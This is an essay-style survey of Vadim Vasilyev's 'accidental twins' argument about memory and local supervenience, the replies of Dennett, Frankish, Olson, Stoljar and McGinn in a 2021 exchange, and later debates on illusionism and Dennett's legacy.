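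In his other argument, Volkov replaces the brain with a computer's hard disk. Anton Kuznetsov of the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies sets out the steps in a 2020 article. The disk could have reached its present state in various ways, and its file system records the order in which files have changed. By Vasilyev's reasoning, the disk could be in the same state while the file system recorded a different order. This is absurd, because the dates on the files are part of the state of the disk. Two physically identical disks have the same dates, and the dates on at least one of them may be wrong.

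Kuznetsov thinks the parallel fails because it leaves out the felt, inner side of memory, which makes the difference in Vasilyev's theory. Volkov had tried to answer this reply. He argued that someone who knows three foreign languages remembers thousands of words, but there does not seem to be anything it is like to remember them all while doing something else. A summer's day at the dacha may come back to her with the smell of cut grass, but only when she recalls it, and it would be odd to suppose that the feeling continues while she is asleep. In the 2021 discussion, Vasilyev answers that he means episodic memory, the kind that brings back images of past events, and that it is absurd to deny that people have it.

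He is right about that, but Volkov's argument does not depend on denying it. However vivid Vera's recollection of the oranges is, one can still ask why it should depend any less on the present state of her brain than the dates depend on the state of the disk. Kuznetsov points to a difference between people and disks but does not show that it makes recollection less dependent on the present state of the brain.

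Volkov also responded to an argument from Vasilyev's 2009 book that local supervenience leads to absurd results. Vasilyev thought that if people with different pasts gradually became physically identical, they would have to forget whatever distinguished them, and someone with enough such doubles would end up remembering almost nothing. Volkov imagined Dan, a businessman born in Boston, and Phil, a restaurant pianist born in Beirut, whose brains come to be in the same state. Asked what they do, both might say that they play the piano. Dan would then have lost his memories of the office but gained false memories of the restaurant, so his mind would be as full as before. This seems a complete answer to the charge of absurdity. It also gives a believer in local supervenience a natural account of Vera and Nina, on which they have the same apparent memories and at least one of them is mistaken.

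### How the rest of the world completes the cause

If Vasilyev is right about the twins, nothing physical in Vera's brain explains why her arm moves towards the juice rather than the Coke, which seems to conflict with causal closure. Many philosophers would say that he has undermined physics, but Vasilyev is less worried. He cites David Papineau's finding that experimental physics did without causal closure until the twentieth century, and notes that some interpretations of quantum mechanics give a conscious observer a role in physical events.

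Vasilyev keeps causal closure because he thinks people cannot help believing it. We all expect the future to resemble the past, but if a physical event could occur without a physical cause, we would have no reason to expect the same result when the same physical circumstances recurred. We could not base that expectation on other people's experiences either, because we cannot observe them. So we have to believe that other people's behaviour has physical causes, and he thinks it reasonable to believe the same of our own.

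Vasilyev tries to keep both conclusions with local interactionism. Vera and Nina have identical brains but live in different places, or perhaps in different worlds with the same laws, so the physical facts outside their brains differ. Vasilyev suggests that the state of Vera's brain and some of these outside facts are together enough to make her take the juice. Someone who considers only her brain has to mention her experience to explain what she does, even though the physical world as a whole contains a physical cause. Global supervenience also holds, since a copy of the entire world would contain the same desire for juice.

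Vasilyev argues that experience still has a role. We normally have no evidence that distant facts affect events directly, he says, so something must explain why they do so here. He proposes that they can do so only where there is experience. Vera's desire would then be a necessary condition for the outside facts to have their effect. In Beavitt's account of the 2014 book, experiences have "causal relevance" but lack "causal efficacy": they produce no effects themselves, but the physical causes would not work without them. Vasilyev therefore denies that he has returned to epiphenomenalism on a larger scale.

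This also gives Vasilyev an answer to the hard problem, which is that brain activity comes with experience because a brain without experience could not work as ours do. He adds that experience lets an organism take account of its own history, which may have been a great evolutionary advantage. But an animal that stored its history in its brain would have the same advantage, so he must be right about memory for this to explain why experience evolved.

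Vasilyev's theory has considerable drawbacks. He accepts a kind of causation at a distance for which he admits there is generally no evidence, and he says it is not immediately clear what the outside facts are. The orange peel from Vera's childhood has presumably rotted away. Even if some trace of it survives in a field, he does not explain how it could influence her arm without sending any signal to her body. His theory also implies that the physical processes inside a brain are incomplete, so a scientist who knew everything about Vera's brain and the signals reaching it could not fully predict what it would do next. This claim is at least partly empirical, which is surprising because Vasilyev is an armchair philosopher.

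It is also hard to say how experience and the outside facts work together. Kuznetsov describes experiences in Vasilyev's theory as local properties that transmit the influence of distant physical factors. But Vasilyev denies that they are links in a chain running from those factors to behaviour, because the next physical event in the chain would then have a non-physical cause. Experience would therefore have to make it possible for the distant factors to cause behaviour without itself passing anything on, and Vasilyev says that it does, but he does not explain how.

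Volkov later tried to use outside differences to defend Dennett. He imagined a collector who receives two physically identical books, knows from their histories that only one is a first edition, keeps that one and sends the other back. Being a first edition is not part of the book's present physical make-up, yet it seems to explain what happens to it. Kuznetsov replied that the collector's knowledge explains the different treatment, since he would have no reason to treat the books differently if he did not know which was which. This objection is reasonable, and it makes Vasilyev's case look stranger. The collector has learned the histories in the ordinary way and has a record of them in his head, whereas the facts that distinguish Vera from Nina have left no physical difference in either of them.

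### Functionalism and machines

If the argument is sound, it is a problem for functionalism. Functionalists usually suppose that the brain is the mechanism that makes a mental state do what it does. On this view, a desire for juice leads someone to choose juice because of how her neurons are connected and what state they are in, so two people with identical brains would have the same desires and respond to the waiter in the same way. Vera and Nina have identical brains but different desires and responses, so their brains could not be the whole mechanism. A functionalist could define their mental states partly by their pasts and surroundings, and say that the two women are in different states because the causes are different. But that would mean giving up the idea that we can explain a person's behaviour by how her brain works and what reaches it through her senses.

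Vasilyev's argument would also be a problem for illusionists, since no description of the brain alone could then fully explain why people say they have qualia. They might look for the missing causes in the wider physical world, where Vasilyev says causal closure holds, but he would reply that those causes work only in the presence of experience.

In a footnote to the 2009 article, Vasilyev argues that if people's behaviour also depends on their individual histories in the way he describes, no purely mechanical system could simulate it exactly, because such a system acts only on its current physical state. He applies this to Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and gives answers that pass for a native speaker's. Searle used the example to argue that the man could do this without understanding anything. Vasilyev says the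 room could not work, because it could not sensibly answer a question such as "What time is it now?" A room with only a fixed rulebook could not, but one with a clock and a rule for reading it could, and a person shut in without a clock could only guess. Similarly, a machine can keep a dated record of its past and consult it, and both the record and the clock reading are part of its current physical state. Vasilyev could reply that two machines with identical records would give identical answers even if one of the records was false, whereas Vera and Nina would each answer from her own past. But his argument about the twins was supposed to prove that, so the Chinese Room gives it no extra support.

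## The 2021 exchange in print and Vasilyev's later assessment

In December 2021 Vasilyev put the case of the accidental twins to five philosophers from outside Russia: Dennett, Frankish, Eric Olson, Daniel Stoljar and Colin McGinn. Evgeny Loginov, chief editor of the Russian philosophy magazine *Date Palm Compote*, published a restatement of the argument with their comments and Vasilyev's replies. In his introduction, Loginov wrote that he knew of no other analytic-style argument about consciousness and causation in contemporary Russian philosophy.

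Vasilyev now tries to refute local supervenience using only the premises about causes and memory, and then uses the premise about behaviour to attack epiphenomenalism. He follows J. L. Mackie in defining a cause as a necessary part of a condition sufficient for the event. He also offers to replace the first premise with the claim that identical local events can follow different ones, which does not mention causes.

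The first question to settle is whether Vera and Nina, whose brains are identical, could remember different childhoods. None of the five respondents accepted the argument that they could.

### Where memories are kept

Frankish accepted both premises but disputed that the conclusion follows from them. He wrote that two brains could in principle reach the same state by different routes, as two Rubik's Cubes can, but that the chance of this ever happening is infinitesimally small. Vasilyev replied, correctly, that his argument requires only that it be possible. Frankish also agreed that memories tend to reflect the past, but doubted that they do so by producing images.

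Frankish's main objection was that memories reflect the past because the brain records it. Vera's summers with her grandmother changed her brain, and she remembers the oranges because some of those changes remain. Nina's brain can match Vera's only if it has the same changes, and then Nina should seem to remember the oranges too. In support, he cited memory loss after brain disease and injury, and the growing body of research on how the brain stores memories.

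Brain damage is weaker evidence against Vasilyev's view than it looks. He can agree that Vera would remember nothing without a working brain, since he claims only that the state of her brain does not settle *what* she remembers. Similarly, a radio with a broken speaker is silent, but two working radios of the same model can play different stations. But those two radios are in different states, because different signals are reaching their circuits, whereas Vera and Nina are in exactly the same state. Vasilyev would need something that affects what a person remembers without altering her brain, and he gives no example.

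Frankish then described an artificial memory that does produce images. A camera beside the eye takes snapshots all day and stores them on a drive in the user's skull. When she says a date and time, the device finds the right snapshot and projects it onto her retina. Two such devices could reach the same state by different routes, and each tends to reflect its user's past, so both of Vasilyev's premises hold, but two devices in the same state still store the same pictures.

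The example reminded Vasilyev of Volkov's criticism, in which a hard disk replaces the brain. Vasilyev agreed that his argument fails for purely physical systems, because the stored pictures are part of the device. But he thought it should work for human memories if they are not physical, or "at least if we do not know that they are".

This does not answer the objection, because Frankish had already imagined someone who grows up with the device and never learns how it works. She does not know that her pictures are physical, so by Vasilyev's standard she may use the argument, and she would wrongly conclude that an identical device could hold different pictures.

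Vasilyev would do better to argue that memories really are not physical. He has reasons for thinking so, including his objection that nobody could verify the identity theory. He returned to this objection in *Empirical Studies and Armchair Philosophy of Consciousness* (2024), where he calls a theory speculative if it contains claims that nobody can directly verify. His example is the identity theory, which he says many self-described empirical theorists of consciousness accept.

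But even if Vasilyev is right about identity, he has not shown that the twins' memories could differ. Chalmers also denies that experiences are physical, but he thinks the laws of nature tie them to brain states. On his view, Vera and Nina would have the same memories, although those memories are not physical.

### Objections from outside illusionism

Olson spelled out the logical problem, which is that two things can each be possible without being possible together. It may rain in Moscow tomorrow, and it may not, but it cannot do both. Different pasts make different memories likely, but it does not follow that memories could differ in the rare case where the brains are the same. Olson illustrated this by replacing "mental" with "physical" in the argument. People with different pasts also tend to differ physically, yet nobody would infer that two people could be physically identical and different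 at once.

He then tried to repair the argument. It would be valid if people with different pasts had to have different memories. But if two people can arrive at the same brain state by an extraordinary coincidence, he saw no reason why they could not arrive at the same memories by coincidence too.

Vasilyev answered that two possible states of affairs can fail to combine only if one excludes the other, and that he had already given reasons to think that identical brains do not exclude different memories. Those reasons address the worry that memories might *be* brain states, but not the possibility that a law of nature rules out the combination. Vasilyev has to exclude that possibility too, because he is arguing about what the laws of nature allow. Whether such a law exists is the point he and his opponents dispute.

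Stoljar reached a similar result with coloured shapes. A red sphere and a red pyramid show that objects of the same shade can differ in shape, and the red sphere and a blue pyramid show that objects of different shapes can differ in colour. It does not follow that two objects of the same shade can differ in colour. He asked Vasilyev whether the people in the premise about memory are physically identical. If they are, the premise already assumes that local supervenience is false. If they are not, the premise is irrelevant to the twins.

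Vasilyev replied that the premise leaves this open and that only the conclusion specifies it. That is true but does not help him, because the premise about shapes and colours also leaves open whether the objects are the same shade. Stoljar pointed out that his own objection, unlike the one Vasilyev had anticipated, does not depend on the identity theory.

McGinn focused on the premise about memory. He might seem to remember playing tennis yesterday because he did, because he played the day before, because he dreamt it or because someone drugged him. The impression could be the same in all four cases because, he thought, his brain would be in a similar state each time. He concluded that memory reflects the past only in normal conditions. Vasilyev needs a much stronger principle, which McGinn thought clearly false. He could not believe that one twin might remember a life in Moscow and the other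 a life in London.

Vasilyev replied that he had never denied that memories can be false, and that he needed only the possibility that they reflect real events. He added that anyone who insists that the same impression requires the same brain state is assuming what they have to prove. He has a point, since McGinn's tennis example does not prove local supervenience. But Vasilyev set out to refute local supervenience, so the burden of proof is his.

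The discussion also partly answered Vasilyev's complaint that philosophers rarely say why they believe in local supervenience. McGinn mentioned evidence that changing the brain is necessary and sufficient for changing a person's state of consciousness. He also suggested that most people are motivated by a wish to avoid dualism. Stoljar said that neuroscience and cognitive science arguably rest on the assumption that physical duplicates have the same experiences.

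One can accept any of these objections, including the one about stored memories, without doubting that qualia exist. Someone certain that Vera's memory of the oranges has a felt quality can still think that Nina, with the same brain, would have a memory that felt just like it.

### Dennett on the first-person perspective

Dennett discussed neither premise. He wrote that he had disagreed with Vasilyev's whole approach from the outset, and that reading the essay had helped him remember that he had put his own view most clearly in his 1978 story "Where Am I?". Vasilyev had defined the phenomenal aspect of a mental state as the one that seems accessible only from the first-person perspective, and this definition reminded Dennett of the story. Dennett thought this perspective was a less secure starting point than many philosophers suppose.

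In the story, Dennett's brain is in a vat and continues to control his body from there. A computer model duplicates the brain's control of the body and runs in step with it as a spare. An unlabelled switch determines which of the two is in charge, and Dennett cannot tell from the inside which one is producing his thoughts and movements. He took this to show that people have poor access to the causes of their own mental activity. He meant the story to dramatise functionalism and head off the hard problem, and he did not think anyone had ever shown it to be incoherent. He complained that generations of philosophers had meanwhile "trudged around inconclusively in the swamp of qualia".

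Dennett called the story a close relative of the twins, but Vasilyev could not see the parallels, and the two cases are nearly opposites. Dennett's brain and computer are physically different but support the same mental life, while Vera and Nina are physically identical but are supposed to have different mental lives. A reader could accept everything in the story and still not know what to say about the twins. The story also gives a believer in qualia little reason to become a functionalist. She might suspect that the computer has no experiences and that Dennett's body would go on talking just as before when the computer took over.

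Dennett's doubt about the first-person perspective is a greater threat to Vasilyev's argument. People are bad at knowing what causes their thoughts, but this matters little because Vasilyev does not rely on introspection to identify those causes. He does rely on the first-person perspective to establish that Vera's memory is a private image, over and above whatever her brain does with information about oranges, and illusionists think people are wrong about exactly that.

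In his reply, Vasilyev took up Dennett's idea of separating the brain from the sense organs and invented a case of his own, rather than defending the first-person perspective. In this case, someone's left eye and ear receive signals from one remote body, her right eye and ear receive signals from another, and she controls both bodies. She would feel that she was in two places at once and could bump into herself in the street. Vasilyev thought such a case might cast doubt on the common claim that experiences are essentially private. He admitted that this might strengthen the identity theory, though not enough to outweigh the reasons against it.

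The admission is generous, since he uses privacy to explain what makes an imagined orange mental, but he may not have needed to make it. Both bodies belong to one person, and a passer-by who saw them collide would still not have her experiences.

Frankish gave a fuller reason for distrusting the first-person perspective. If mental states are complicated brain states, he argued, then introspection must depend on mechanisms in the brain that monitor other parts of it. Natural selection would have shaped these mechanisms to help people control themselves and deal with one another, which does not require representing brain states in detail, or even as brain states. He borrowed Dennett's comparison with a computer's graphical interface, which hides what the machine is doing so that people can use it. He also mentioned the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's more daring proposal that evolution favoured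 people who thought themselves metaphysically special.

He presented this as a suggestion. It would explain why Vasilyev's argument is attractive despite failing, but it does not show that the argument fails. The premises about causes and memory do not mention any gap between mind and brain, but readers who already feel that memories are distinct from neurons will hardly notice that Vasilyev still has to show that the two can vary separately. Vasilyev acknowledged Frankish's view that the argument mainly reveals the strength of mistaken intuitions, but did not respond to it.

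Beavitt thought that Dennett's remark about the first-person perspective seemed to miss Vasilyev's main points entirely. He also complained that Dennett recommended functionalism without saying where it would lead or why anyone should follow. Both criticisms are largely justified. Dennett never mentions memory, and he claims that details in Vasilyev's discussion favour functionalism but does not say which ones. However, "entirely" is too strong, because Dennett did pick out a definition that Vasilyev needs.

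Beavitt is less convincing about the other respondents, whose objections he attributes largely to a wish to avoid relativism. Olson and Stoljar were asking whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which has nothing to do with relativism. Beavitt also says the essence of Vasilyev's position is its potential usefulness, more than its being truer than functionalism. But in the 2021 paper, Vasilyev says he will show that the mental does not locally supervene on the physical at all, which is a claim about what is true.

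### After the exchange

The printed discussion ends with Vasilyev's replies, and neither Dennett nor Frankish seems to have answered them.

Vasilyev and Anton Kuznetsov also criticise the idea that consciousness is a cognitive error in an undated podcast from the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies. They discuss the mirror box, in which a reflection of one hand appears where the other should be. According to the published outline, the lesson is that people go wrong in interpreting their experience, not about consciousness itself. The outline also distinguishes knowing that one is conscious from being sensitive to changes in one's conscious states, so a person who fails to notice herself gradually warming up may still know that she feels something. These are good answers to anyone who infers from particular mistakes that consciousness is unreal, but illusionists would say that the belief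 in qualia is one of the misinterpretations.

In the 2024 article on armchair philosophy, Vasilyev does not name Dennett or illusionism, but he explains why he finds functional accounts of experience incomplete. In his example, engineers who find an unfamiliar yellow part in a new engine can explain it by discovering what it does. If someone objects that an unpainted part would have worked just as well, they can reply that the colour is irrelevant to their purposes. With consciousness, Vasilyev says, the "colour" is what we want to explain, so a theorist has to show why the brain could not do the same job without experience. An illusionist would answer that the part is not painted, and that the theorist only has to explain why everyone is so sure it is yellow.

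He also suggests a new way to understand how experience could matter if all the causes of behaviour are physical. Experiences might resemble physical constants, which affect how physical processes unfold without being events in those processes. This makes it easier to see how Vera's desire could make a difference without being one of the events that cause her behaviour. But desires, unlike the constants, differ between Vera and Nina and change over time, so we still need an explanation of why a given experience occurs when it does.

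Vasilyev does not appear to have published anything further on illusionism in 2025 or 2026. In *Феноменальное сознание* ("Phenomenal consciousness"), Danil Melnikov (2026) contrasts illusionism with an approach drawn partly from Vasilyev's *Consciousness and Things*. He says that illusionists accept only what the best scientific theories need, while philosophers who take the other approach start from beliefs that arise in everyone's experience. In his view, neither side can refute the other because each appeals to a standard that the other rejects, and he recommends keeping both as rival schemes for the time being.

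Melnikov does find a weakness in the case for illusionism. Illusionists distrust introspection because it can go wrong and nobody can check it independently. But people can check perception only with more perception, by looking again, touching or asking someone else, and they do not conclude that tables are illusory. If illusionists reply that tables fit into the scientific picture and qualia do not, Melnikov thinks they still have to show that the misfit is more than a gap in present knowledge. His account of the stalemate fits the dispute over qualia better than the one over the twins, since both sides accept the rules of logic that Olson and Stoljar appealed to.

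Dennett died on 19 April 2024, aged 82. Dan Hutto, in *Daniel C. Dennett (1942-2024)*, wrote that philosophers heard the news with "tremendous sadness". Later that year *Voprosy Filosofii* published Vasilyev's essay on Dennett's life, character and work, which draws on his own observations and Dennett's autobiographical writings. Vasilyev (2024), in *Daniel Dennett*, treats *Content and Consciousness* as the basis of all Dennett's later work and *Consciousness Explained* as his main philosophical achievement, although Vasilyev rejects its central claims.

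Vasilyev thinks that Dennett at first worked on the verge of paradox and did not fear counterintuitive claims, but later moved to positions that expressed the general sentiments of cognitive scientists. Dennett's statements only partly support this. He saw his theory converging with the global workspace model, and by 2010 he was dismissing the idea of zombies, although he had once said that we all are zombies. But he denied in the same interview that "fame in the brain" was a new theory, and in 2021 he answered Vasilyev with a story he had written 43 years earlier. Some of the convergence may also have come from cognitive scientists moving towards him.

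Vasilyev also points out that Dennett believed that consciousness is illusory and free will is real, and calls the combination nontrivial. The two men were closer on free will. Loginov reports that Vasilyev considers it compatible with causal closure, because he treats desires as conditions under which physical causes take effect.

The essay also discusses Dennett's dislike of academic philosophy, which Vasilyev had encountered in the 2010 interview and in the comment about the swamp of qualia. Vasilyev still concludes that Dennett had a good influence on academic philosophy and that philosophers should not lose his legacy.
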